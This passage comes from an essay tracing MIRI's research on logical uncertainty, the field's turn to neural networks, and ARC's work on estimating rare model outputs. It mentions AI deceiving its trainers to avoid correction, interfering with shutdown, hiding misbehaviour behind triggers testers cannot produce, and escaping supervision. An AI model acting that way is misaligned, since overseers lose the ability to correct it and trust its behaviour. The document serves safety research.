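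The people who investigated these failures did not trace any of them to a missing theory of reasoning. That supports Dewey, who expected early failures to reveal a need for such a theory if there was one. This evidence is not conclusive, because engineers usually look for causes they can change, and a team without a theory of reasoning could easily overlook its absence. Still, advanced AI has so far come from the kind of system that Dewey thought MIRI's theory was least likely to apply to, so his 25% now looks generous. His preference for learning from people also looks right as a judgement about which research would be more useful by 2026.

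His reservation about logical uncertainty has not been resolved. People can rate a flattering answer correctly once they notice the flattery, but Bowkis and colleagues warned that they may misjudge how much test results show about a system's behaviour in situations nobody can safely test. When a trained network's weights are known, much of the uncertainty about that behaviour is logical, because the weights already determine its response to any given input. More human feedback would not help if the people giving it don't know what good reasoning about such situations looks like.

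## How research effort moved to machine learning

MIRI began planning for trained networks before Dewey published his doubts. In May 2016, MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor announced that about half of the research team would spend most of the next year on AI systems built with machine learning. That July, Taylor, Yudkowsky, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch set out an agenda for this work in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. The rest of the team continued with the 2014 agenda, and MIRI published its work on logical induction in September.

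The new agenda described eight problems. One arises when the training data fit more than one rule. If every photograph of a husky also shows snow, the photographs alone don't establish whether "husky" means the dog or the snow. Taylor and her co-authors wanted systems that would detect such an ambiguity and ask a person. They also asked how people could judge the work of a system that has more knowledge than they do, and how to make a system pursue a goal without taking it to extremes.

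Taylor and LaVictoire left MIRI in 2017, Critch moved much of his work to other organisations in Berkeley, and work on the agenda mostly stopped. The cause seems to have been the loss of staff rather than a judgement that the problems weren't worth studying. Several of those problems resemble questions that safety teams at AI companies study today.

### The search for an alternative to gradient descent

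In 2017 MIRI started its next large programme, which moved away from ordinary machine learning. Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to reduce the error on some examples. The resulting network can work very well without anyone knowing why. In 2018 Nate Soares wrote that a very capable system built on the principles of the time would be "too opaque to align in practice", even if researchers made existing systems much more robust.

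MIRI therefore looked for another way of finding good designs. It had to be as widely applicable as gradient descent and transparent from the start, but not necessarily as fast or convenient. The researchers also tried to identify parts of thinking that people could follow step by step, and built software to test their intuitions about particular alignment problems.

The programme suited MIRI's circumstances. Only a rare kind of mathematician could speed up its earlier research, whereas good engineers could contribute to the new work. MIRI also had more money than before, and many of its researchers worried about the pace of machine learning.

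None of this was a judgement against logical uncertainty, since Soares still described the problems of embedded agency, which include it, as "a major focus" that MIRI would study in parallel. He said the new programme was another way to attack the same confusions, and that people who weren't excited by logical inductors probably wouldn't be excited by it either. None of the researchers expected the work to die soon, he reported, and some hoped it would open a way to attack every basic alignment problem.

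Outsiders had to take much of this on trust. MIRI had stopped publishing most of its research by default, because it feared that its results might help somebody build dangerous AI sooner. Soares said, for example, that he had come across a solution to the original version of the tiling problem while working on the new programme, and he promised a paper soon, "or, at least, eventually".

### The verdict of 2020

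Two years later Soares reported in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the programme had "largely failed", and that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. This was partly because the work was going too slowly, given how soon very capable AI might arrive and how hard they thought alignment was. Soares compared the field to a project with a deadline, where a team moving too slowly to meet it should try something else.

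He did not know why it had failed. MIRI might have carried out the plan badly, the subject might be too difficult, or the underlying theory might be wrong. Many people at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the research, and others began looking for new approaches.

His verdict applied to the engineering programme, not to agent foundations. In the same update, MIRI named two pieces of theory, Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames and Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism, as its most interesting public work of the year. Most models of an agent assume a fixed boundary between the agent and its environment, but in Garrabrant's model the boundary depends on how one chooses to divide up the situation. Infra-Bayesianism describes how to reason when none of the hypotheses one can consider is exactly true, a difficulty that an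 adviser to the Open Philanthropy Project had complained about in 2016. MIRI hoped it would also help to combine probability with logical deduction, which is a large part of the problem of logical uncertainty.

MIRI never moved its main effort to mainstream machine learning, and its leaders did not conclude that they should have worked on neural networks as others had. They remained "quite pessimistic" about most other alignment proposals and said their next direction was unlikely to resemble the popular ones. One MIRI researcher, Evan Hubinger, did study neural networks, and his largest project that year compared eleven proposals for making advanced systems safe.

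### The turn to policy

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a better plan, and in 2023 began to shift from technical research towards public communication and policy, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. Harlan Stewart, of its communications team, explained in 2024 that MIRI had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments might stop the most advanced AI development for long enough to find a way forward.

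Several events of 2023 had encouraged that hope. GPT-4 was more impressive than some at MIRI had expected. Policymakers and the public took the risk of extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected, and leading AI scientists warned of it publicly. MIRI's leaders still thought policy was very unlikely to work, but they chose it because every other plan they knew of seemed even less likely to succeed.

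In a note attached to the announcement, one dissenter argued that MIRI's real advantage in the longer run was research, and suggested that the institute use its experience in agent foundations to develop theory that could support safety standards.

MIRI closed its agent foundations team in mid-2024. Abram Demski's *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) describes the closure as part of the change of strategy. Demski had spent much of the first half of the year on the discussions that led to the decision, and he does not report that anyone had decided the problems were unimportant. Several people, some of them at MIRI, advised him to continue roughly the same research, and he planned to keep working on tiling.

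At the end of that year MIRI said it had concluded that alignment research, its own and everyone else's, had "gone far too slowly to prevent disaster". It continued to support a small amount of technical research.

MIRI explained these decisions by saying that time was short and progress was slow. It did not argue that logical uncertainty had turned out to be unimportant. Soares and Yudkowsky came to a more drastic conclusion, that people should not try to align smarter-than-human AI at their present level of ability. They would prefer humanity to find ways of making people more intelligent first and leave alignment to those people, which implies that the problem is too hard for people today but no less important.

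### Short time and slow progress

Statements from MIRI's leaders strongly support two explanations for the shift, that they expected advanced AI soon and that the research was going slowly. These are hard to separate. A theory that would take thirty years to complete is worth starting if advanced AI is forty years away but probably not if it is ten years away, although the theory is equally important in both cases. If the theory would take only five years, it could be worth starting even with ten years left.

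Soares gave up on the engineering programme in 2020, before ChatGPT or GPT-4 existed, so those systems could explain the later turn to policy but not the programme's failure. In late 2023 MIRI polled most of its researchers on when artificial general intelligence would arrive. The median answer was nine years and the average 14.6, with one outlier at 52. But MIRI said that even before GPT-4 it had expected AI soon, so these figures don't show how much its expectations had changed.

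It is also unclear why progress was slow. The slow progress is much better evidence about the prospects of similar research if the problems were simply too hard than if MIRI organised the work badly. There is some evidence of bad organisation. Demski thought secrecy had slowed the research considerably by cutting it off from feedback, and he said he never understood how secret results were supposed to help. People at MIRI assumed that if they found something good enough, "something would happen", but he did not know what. Taylor wrote in 2021 that, before she left, MIRI had told researchers not even to ask one another what they were working on, in case the answer was secret.

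Secrecy cannot fully explain the move away from logical uncertainty, though. MIRI published logical induction, and Garrabrant, Demski and Kosoy continued to publish theoretical work afterwards. Other researchers were free to build on logical induction, but the questions it left open proved hard, and MIRI's own grade for progress fell sharply the following year.

### The opacity of deep learning

The opacity of neural networks was clearly a reason for the 2017 programme, in which MIRI sought a replacement for gradient descent because that method produces systems that nobody understands. It is harder to show that opacity led to the later decisions. Soares did not mention it when he listed possible causes of the failure in 2020, and people at MIRI have denied that the rise of deep learning affects their central argument.

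Clara Collier raised this issue in 2025 when she reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for the magazine *Asterisk*. She pointed out that today's AI systems are completely different from those Yudkowsky imagined in 2008, yet he draws the same conclusions about them. When the objection came up again during MIRI's fundraiser at the end of that year, an employee replied that Yudkowsky's guesses about which kind of AI would succeed had never been crucial to his case. On this view, a powerful system would be very hard to align even if people had built it from parts they thoroughly understood, and training it instead makes alignment harder still.

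The usefulness of a theory of reasoning depends heavily on how AI is built. A designer who specifies how a system handles uncertainty can replace a bad method with a better one, but a developer who trains a network has no obvious place to put the better method and can only reward the network for answers that look right. Deep learning may therefore have removed the most direct use for answers to MIRI's questions without changing the questions themselves. If so, the failure of the 2017 programme was also a serious loss for the theory, because the programme was MIRI's main attempt to create a kind of AI to which such a theory could apply.

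### People and money

A lack of money did not drive these choices. In 2020 MIRI received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from other donors, and it decided not to hold a fundraiser while its plans were uncertain. At the end of 2024, a few months after it closed the agent foundations team, MIRI expected to have $16 million in reserve, enough to operate for just over two years. It could have paid a handful of theorists for much longer if it had thought that the best use of the money.

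The rest of the field is a different matter. Stephen McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, listed the organisations that work on technical AI safety and estimated how many full-time researchers, or the equivalent in part-time ones, each of them had. He put the total at 604 in 2025. Adding up his estimates by type of research gives these figures:

| Main type of research | Full-time equivalents in 2025 |
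|---|---|
| Interpretability (what happens inside a network) | 122 |
| Evaluations (tests for dangerous abilities or behaviour) | 100 |
| Safety of language models | 82 |
| Agent foundations | 8 |
| All other types | 292 |

Agent foundations accounts for eight people, or 1.3% of McAleese's total. Five worked at Dovetail Research, two at CORAL and one at Orthogonal, all small organisations. McAleese had counted another ten at MIRI until 2024, so by his figures the field lost more than half its people when MIRI's team closed. Most of the work in his largest category, "miscellaneous", is also empirical.

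These numbers are rough. McAleese based what he called an "intuitive guess" on each organisation's website, its publications and its staff's LinkedIn pages. He gave each organisation a single category, so all 40 people he counted at Anthropic appear under interpretability. He also missed independent researchers, who by then included Demski, and people in university departments that do not call their research AI safety. But even if he had missed two-thirds of the people in agent foundations and nobody in other areas, the true share in agent foundations would still be under 4%.

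McAleese's estimates are much less useful for showing when the balance changed. For earlier years he assumed that each organisation had always been as large as it was in 2025, which gives Google DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010. One reader who was in the field in 2015 remembered at most 30 people in it, while McAleese's method gives about 50. In replies to readers of another copy of the analysis, McAleese said he found the organisations with ordinary web searches and an AI research tool, then checked their websites himself.

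Another survey, Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), draws the boundaries differently. It estimates that more than 500 people work "in some sense" on iterative alignment alone, which means adjusting a model until its answers improve. Most of them are on the teams at AI companies that turn a trained network into a product. The review lists ten publications for the year under agent foundations and four under tiling, compared with 44 for a single interpretability technique. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each topic, were not specialists in most of them, and used only public material. They also say they mostly found work on problems already clear enough to write papers about, which would tend to leave out research meant to clarify unclear problems.

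Conference papers give almost the same proportion as McAleese's count. The three main machine learning conferences accepted 55,794 papers between 2019 and the middle of 2026. From their titles and abstracts, a language model classified 2,328 as AI safety, including 657 as interpretability and only 27 as agent foundations. This measure undercounts theorists' work, which is often published on web forums instead, but it doesn't rely on guesses about team sizes.

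*A genealogy of AI safety*, a database of events up to June 2026, classifies 67% of the field's events from 2005 to 2013 as "foundations and strategy", but only 6% of those from 2024 onwards. This comparison needs care because the early figure represents just six of nine events, the category also includes forecasting and general work on the future of humanity, and the database covers recent years in more detail. Its compiler believes that abstract theories of agents stopped convincing donors once large neural networks became the obvious route to advanced AI. The event counts can't confirm this explanation, although they can show that recorded activity declined after 2021.

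The evidence about donors is mixed. Demski had no funding when he announced his departure, and set up a page where readers could pay him directly. But Kosoy's research on a mathematical theory of agents has had support from the British government's AI Security Institute and its research agency ARIA, as well as from Coefficient Giving, the new name for Open Philanthropy. Theory became a small part of a much larger budget, but some funders continued to pay for it.

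The balance of research effort changed mainly because hundreds of newcomers chose to study neural networks. Few people left logical uncertainty for machine learning, since few had ever worked on it. Even if MIRI had kept all ten of its theorists, agent foundations would have made up only about 3% of McAleese's total.

In December 2024, John Wentworth, an independent researcher who works on a theory of how minds form concepts, argued in *The Field of AI Alignment: A Postmortem* that researchers avoid the hard parts of alignment and choose problems on which they can make visible progress. He compared the field to the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. In his view, newcomers then learn from these researchers which problems to choose.

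Career incentives probably explain some of the move to machine learning, since it is easier to get a job, a grant or a conference paper with an experiment than with a half-formed definition. But newcomers also had a good reason that Soares and Fallenstein's readers lacked in 2014. By the 2020s there were capable AI systems to study, which sometimes deceived people or ignored instructions, and a researcher could test an idea about them in a week and find out if it was wrong.

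### A detour or unfinished work

Christiano made the value of such experiments his main point in a 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agreed that people may have only one chance to align the first AI system capable of destroying them, but, unlike Yudkowsky, he expected them to learn a lot beforehand from ordinary trial and error with weaker systems. If he is right, researchers who spent years on ideal reasoners missed a chance to learn from experiments.

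Rohin Shah has made a similar choice in practice. He had argued that MIRI's theories would be too imprecise to build on, and by 2025 he was the lead author of Google DeepMind's public plan for AI safety. The plan assumes that advanced AI will come from continuing present methods. It relies on better training and human oversight, with monitoring and other safeguards in case the training fails, and does not depend on a theory of ideal reasoning.

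In the discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, a potential donor asked which projects had succeeded, how MIRI could tell, and what each had cost. An employee, giving a personal opinion, called the agent foundations team a "slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency in AI. The employee said that a later research push, apparently the engineering programme, had been the right bet but had produced "essentially" nothing. The employee did not give a cost for either.

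MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2024, at least $32 million in total. Most of that did not go to logical uncertainty. The engineering programme was the largest research project for the first part of the period, and communications and policy became the main focus towards the end. The complaint about wasted money therefore applies much more strongly to the engineering programme than to the theory, which used the time of a few mathematicians. But those mathematicians were unusually talented, and some could probably have done good work on neural networks.

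The claim that MIRI's ideas have spread is easiest to check for those in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Hubinger and four co-authors, including Garrabrant. It grew out of the part of embedded agency concerned with how an agent can keep its own components from working against it. The paper pointed out that gradient descent might produce a network that pursues goals of its own, and that such a network could behave well in training to avoid correction. AI companies now test their models for this kind of deception, and Hubinger leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in the company's alignment methods.

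The off switch is another example. Researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere now test whether language models interfere with attempts to shut them down, a problem MIRI raised early on. In both cases, MIRI helped state a problem that others could later study in real systems, which is what Yudkowsky had said the work was for.

However, neither idea depends on a theory of logical uncertainty. Researchers can ask whether a network is deceiving its trainers without knowing how a bounded reasoner should assign probabilities to theorems. The success of these ideas is good evidence that people at MIRI identified some important questions before others did, but weak evidence that logical uncertainty was one of them.

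Other defenders of the research say that its questions are still open. Demski wrote in 2024 that confusion about basic concepts, such as what human values are, is still the main obstacle to progress in AI safety. Jeremy Gillen and Peter Barnett of MIRI argued in a report that training powerful AI will lead to catastrophe by default unless there are fundamental advances.

Both could be right about the gap in our understanding even if logical uncertainty is not the best place to start filling it. Their argument is still a reason to reject the suggestion that the field moved on because it had found a better solution. Developers have trained their models to behave much better, but they have not shown how a reasoner with limited computing power should judge claims it has not had time to work out. Christiano, one of the people who had argued against giving the problem priority, has since worked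 on it himself. In 2021 he founded the Alignment Research Center, whose researchers are looking for heuristic estimators, procedures that could estimate what a neural network will do without running it on every input.

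## Logical uncertainty about what a neural network will do

Developers can read every weight in a neural network they train, and they know the rule that combines the weights with an input to produce an output. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. If its developers set it to always pick the token it rates highest, each text has exactly one continuation, which they can find by running the model. But they can't run it on every text, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 texts only twenty tokens long, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The weights already determine whether any of those texts would make the model print a certain harmful command, so developers who don't know the answer are logically uncertain about it.

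People trying to predict what a neural network will do are like an observer who has the blueprint of a Rube Goldberg machine but can't work out where the ball will drop. MIRI mostly studied logical uncertainty as a problem for a future AI system reasoning about the world, whereas here the bounded reasoners are people reasoning about the AI.

Paul Christiano, who returned to the Alignment Research Center (ARC) as executive director in 2026, writes in *Returning to ARC* that he can measure GPT-5.6's success rate on random mathematics problems by testing it, but can't derive that rate from the way the model works. He thinks this ignorance is at the root of the alignment problem, because people who don't know why a network works can't tell which new inputs would make it stop working.

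Testing is the usual substitute for such an explanation, and it works well for common behaviour. But if a model does something on only one input in a billion, a million random tests have only a 0.1% chance of revealing it. In a service that handles a billion similar requests a day, it would happen about once a day.

### Estimates that arguments can revise

A proof covering all inputs would settle what a network will do, but such proofs are usually infeasible. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) start from how mathematicians estimate what they cannot prove. A random number x near 10,000 has roughly a 1 in 9 chance of being prime. The chance that x and x + 2 are both prime is hard to calculate, but if the two events are unrelated it is about 1 in 85. When you know nothing about how two events are related, the default is to multiply their probabilities,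 which Christiano and colleagues call the presumption of independence.

Anyone who notices a relation between the two numbers can overturn the default. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which makes it more likely to be prime. All the known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30%. The default also gives 1 in 85 for x and x + 1, but one of them must be even, so they can't both be prime unless x is 2.

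Christiano and colleagues want a program that reasons this way, which they call a heuristic estimator. It takes a precisely defined quantity and a set of arguments, which may be incomplete, and always returns a number. With no arguments, it returns a default guess. It does not have to find the arguments itself. An ordinary proof checker, by contrast, takes a statement and a supposed proof, and if the proof fails, it leaves open whether the statement is true.

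Suppose a network gives a dangerous answer only when two of its internal units, A and B, are both active, and each is active on 1% of inputs.

1. With no argument about how A and B are related, the estimate is 1% × 1%, or 0.01% of inputs.
2. Someone shows that both units depend on an earlier unit, C. It is active on 2% of inputs, and A and B are each active on half of those inputs and no others. The estimator now presumes independence only among the inputs that activate C, and returns 2% × 50% × 50%, or 0.5%. The danger looks fifty times greater than before.
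3. Someone else shows that A also needs a positive signal from a further unit, D, while B needs a negative one. A and B can never be active together, so the estimate falls to zero.

These revisions didn't require running the network. But the argument about C, though valid, moved the estimate further from the truth. Christiano and colleagues expect this to happen with any estimator, however good. An estimate is therefore only as trustworthy as the search for arguments behind it, and it doesn't include the risk that someone will find another argument.

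They list six properties that a good estimator should have. For example, its estimates should add up as averages do, and it should ignore irrelevant arguments and be able to use any proof. They knew of no estimator with all six. One simple candidate takes the midpoint between the best proven upper and lower bounds. Suppose nobody can prove anything about the answers to two yes-or-no questions, A and B. There are four combinations of answers, and the midpoint rule gives each a probability of one half, so the probabilities add up to 2 instead of 1.

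*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it can predict that further arguments would on average double its estimate, its current estimate should already be twice as high.

### Rare outputs of small language models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) turned part of this programme into a task on which estimation methods can be scored. Each method gets a model, an exact procedure for generating random inputs and a yes-or-no property of the output, and must estimate how often the output has that property when it is too rare to measure by sampling.

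The experiments used small language models with one, two and four layers, and eight recipes for generating inputs, such as random English words or fragments of Python code. The task was to estimate how often a model would rate a particular token highest. Most combinations of model and recipe were tested on 256 tokens, with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. The true probabilities came from running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs, but each estimation method was allowed only about 65,000 runs. Plain sampling would almost always have returned zero with so few runs, so the experiments represented it by the best single estimate that could be applied to every token.

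Two of their methods search for inputs that produce the token. They sample promising inputs more often than the recipe does and then correct for the change, so a successful input that has become 1,000 times as common counts a thousandth as much. One method adjusts each position in the text separately. The other takes a random walk through whole texts, so it can find tokens that matter in combination.

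The remaining two methods work even if the rare output never appears in the samples. The simpler one fits a bell curve to the gap between the token's score and the highest score. The other, which uses the presumption of independence, records the model's internal activity just before the output and splits each record into two uncorrelated parts. It then treats the parts as independent and pairs the first part of every record with the second part of every other, which turns 65,000 real runs into over 4 billion artificial ones.

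Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p as p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. A perfect estimate scores 0, one that is ten times too high scores 1.4, and one that is ten times too low scores 6.7. These are the average scores, after a standard adjustment to each method's output:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
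| Recombined activity | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Search, position by position | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Search by random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Every method beat the single guess, and the searches did best. Even so, on the largest model, the best method scored slightly worse than estimates that were always ten times too high would have. Giving the recombination method many more runs helped only up to a point, and Wu and Hilton concluded that the two parts it recombines were not independent enough.

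They still preferred methods that don't search, because searching for bad inputs fails if nobody can find one. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code. Finding an input that gives a chosen code is practically impossible, but anyone can estimate the probability that a random input gives that code by treating the bits as independent coin tosses. A deceptive model might likewise misbehave only on a signal that its testers cannot produce.

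In July 2026, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* addressed the same task with a new family of scoring rules and a method that breaks a rare event into a chain of more common steps. For example, a one-in-a-million event might become six steps, each with a 1 in 10 chance. Wu and Hilton had pointed out that an earlier method of this kind, for image classifiers, still has to find examples of the rare output.

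### Doing better than sampling

Because searching had worked best on language models, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) moved to much simpler networks and set itself a more specific goal. ARC's *Competing with sampling* introduced this goal in 2025 as the "matching sampling principle". In a talk, *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton explains the principle as the conjecture that if random sampling can estimate a quantity, a method that analyses the system's structure can estimate it at least as well.

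The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls such a method "mechanistic". In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Michael Winer, who speaks for himself rather than for ARC, admits that the term has no clear definition. The usual rule is never to assume that behaviour you haven't seen resembles behaviour you have. His example is estimating how many of the numbers up to 2^30, about a billion, have an even number of prime factors. Score each number +1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't, and suppose that 1,000 random numbers add up to +40. Sampling then gives an estimate of 0.04 for the average over the whole billion. A mechanistic estimate starts from the presumptions that the two kinds are equally common and that one number's score is no guide to another's. The 1,000 known scores then shift the average by only 40 in a billion, so the estimate stays almost exactly zero. This is much closer to the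 truth, because mathematicians have proved that the two kinds balance in the long run. If either presumption were wrong, the estimate could be terrible, but ARC hopes that there would then be an argument that corrects it.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to untrained networks with random weights. Its method estimates the average output of one particular network over random inputs. It does this by calculating the distribution of activity in each layer, using only the weights and the distribution in the previous layer.

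For example, suppose a single unit adds 0.6 times one input to 0.8 times another, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. If the inputs are independent and follow the standard bell curve, the sum follows the same curve, and a formula gives an average output of 0.40. Averaging 100 random trials instead would typically give an error of about 0.06. If the inputs had a correlation of 0.5, the sum would vary more and the average output would be 0.49, so the method also has to track how pairs of units vary together. Versions that use more computation track groups of three or four units. Each version extends the presumption of independence by ignoring relations among larger groups.

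Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a high enough target accuracy, their best method needs less computation than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. In experiments on networks 256 units wide, it beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling.

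They also estimated how often an output would exceed a high threshold, using a computing budget equal to 5,695 samples. With that budget, sampling is less accurate than guessing zero for events rarer than 1 in 5,695. Their method had an error below 30% for events a hundred times rarer than that, and it beat every alternative they tried until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer than 1 in 5,695.

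The 2024 methods that didn't search also beat sampling, but they started from about 65,000 runs of the model. The new method is an advance because it runs no inputs through the network. But a random network hasn't learned anything, including how to deceive. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, the training worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suspect this is because their guarantees don't cover partly trained networks.

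### Two answers to the same ignorance

Logical induction and heuristic estimation start from the same idea of probability. Winer defines the probabilities that ARC works with as the best guesses of a smart gambler with limited computing power, both about empirical facts and about logical ones, such as whether the trillionth digit of pi is even. The rule that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors also resembles the condition that no efficient trader can exploit a logical inductor's prices, since a trader could bet on a predictable error.

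A logical inductor comes to rely on a program that has a good enough track record. ARC rules out this inference for a neural network, because training has shaped the weights to look good to people and may have shaped them to deceive. A heuristic estimate must instead come from an argument about how the particular network produces its outputs, and someone who doubts the estimate can examine that argument.

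The guarantees also differ. Logical induction guarantees good beliefs only in the limit. The theorem by Wu and colleagues is also about a limit, as networks get wider, but they measured the error on networks of a fixed size, with a fixed compute budget. In 2016 an adviser to the Open Philanthropy Project complained that MIRI's work lacked results about fixed systems, and these measurements are results of that kind.

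Logical induction still has two advantages over heuristic estimation. First, Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm meeting their criterion exists, whereas nobody has found a general heuristic estimator. Second, their inductor eventually corrects its mistakes. A heuristic estimator can give a probability of 1 to the false claim that infinitely many pairs x and x + 1 are both prime, and it will keep that answer until someone supplies the missing argument. Christiano and colleagues do not require its probabilities to be calibrated.

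### From random networks to trained ones

The four-layer networks in the 2026 experiments had about 330,000 weights, while the largest language models may have trillions. Other difficulties are worse than size, since the method becomes more accurate as networks get wider. Wu and colleagues don't know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling on very deep random networks, or on narrow ones when extreme accuracy is needed. Training is a harder problem than depth or narrowness, because it makes the weights depend on one another in ways that lead to wrong estimates if one presumes independence.

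ARC's plan is to find those relations during training and give them to the estimator as arguments. Winer explains that looking for them afterwards might be too late. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing useful beyond what it does on each input. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, studying the finished network would be hopeless, but someone who had watched the training might know how it worked. Winer concedes that ARC doesn't fully understand even one interesting example of turning structure into a better estimate, and writes that continued failure to find one "will be a huge red flag".

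David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from 2023 to 2025 and left very sceptical of its larger plans, raises a different problem in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. A language model given "Barack" will predict "Obama" because of American history, so someone analysing only the weights has to accept the pairing as a brute fact. But if they can accept brute facts, they might also accept that the model behaves nicely whenever people ask it to, which is what needs explaining. Hilton agreed, after some discussion, that no realistic use of the method can avoid this problem.

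Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC had since become clearer about what it aims to explain. It now tries to explain everything that is purely a matter of computation, such as how much more likely a chess program is to lose without its queen, and to accept facts without explanation only when they are about the data. It also prefers those facts to be simple, like "Obama follows Barack", rather than about as complicated as the model itself, like "this model always behaves nicely".

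This is a better answer than ARC had before, but it is still only a plan. It also relies on learning about the data from samples, which Winer considers safe because nature, unlike a trained network, has not been optimised to fool us. That seems right for weather records, but less so for a chatbot that receives messages from other AI systems or from people trying to break its safeguards.

Christiano describes the programme as two bets. He thinks the first, that everything a network does has a good explanation, is very likely to be true. He gives less than even odds to the second, that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. Overall, he puts the chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a good chance ARC will find that out within 6 to 12 months.

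### Who else is asking

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) partly funded the 2026 work on random networks through its Alignment Project, which supports outside research. *Probabilistic Methods*, one of the project's lists of open problems, includes finding methods that do better on Wu and Hilton's task. It also includes the question of whether researchers can extend that work to construct the situations in which a model would behave maliciously. AISI is concerned that a system trying to escape supervision might misbehave only in the rare cases where its supervisors are bound to miss it.

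The same page also uses MIRI's old vocabulary in a question about which mathematical frameworks could support "sound reasoning under logical uncertainty and logical non-omniscience". The question is part of a plan to make AI systems reason in partly formal language, so that people and programs can check each step. A related problem on the list is how a system can keep its probabilities consistent when it describes the world at several levels of detail. Here, as in MIRI's work, the bounded reasoner is the AI.

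Lionel Levine also treats the subject as open in his September 2026 invitation to mathematicians. He suggests logical induction as a way to judge unfamiliar programs and poses a more concrete problem. Löb's theorem turns a proof of "if P is provable, then P" into a proof of P, and Levine asks how much longer the second proof can be. An answer would help show how large FairBot's search has to be. As a first step, he suggests writing two simple programs and tabulating the shortest search that makes them cooperate.

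Levine discusses neural networks under a separate heading, "legibility". He asks for training methods that produce networks people can understand, and for a theory of which algorithm a network learns when many would fit the data. He does not present these as problems of logical uncertainty, although a good answer to either would reduce uncertainty about what a network will do.

### Rivals and ancestors

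ARC's most obvious competitor is interpretability research, which has far more people. Its researchers look inside trained networks, test their ideas by experiment and accept explanations that cover only part of a network's behaviour. One commenter on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* liked ARC's ideas but wanted a less ambitious version that would help interpretability researchers by improving and testing the assumptions people make when they analyse a model. ARC replied that this was probably the best critique of its agenda in years. Christiano regards the most ambitious interpretability research as quite similar to his own programme, and thinks ARC is significantly more likely to succeed. Nobody has yet tested that claim, because ARC's best results concern networks with nothing in them to interpret.

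The programme may also prove unnecessary. Christiano puts the chance that existing safety methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman at only 20–30%. If those methods could work but developers apply them badly, a theory of estimation may not help much. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from 20% to 19.6%, which he considers a very good return for one small organisation.

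This work continues MIRI's only in part. Christiano links the two, having helped develop the 2013 probabilistic logic and the theorem about FairBot. Both efforts also try to assign reasonable probabilities to facts that one lacks the time to compute. But the theory has other roots. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* names a 2012 discussion by the number theorist Terence Tao as perhaps the closest earlier attempt to formalise this kind of estimation. ARC also accepts that AI systems will be trained networks, which MIRI had hoped to replace with something more transparent.

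The two programmes would also produce different things. A working heuristic estimator would let people estimate how often a given network will do something terrible and train it to do so less often. It would not specify how the network itself should assign probabilities to claims it has no time to check, which is what MIRI wanted to know in 2014.
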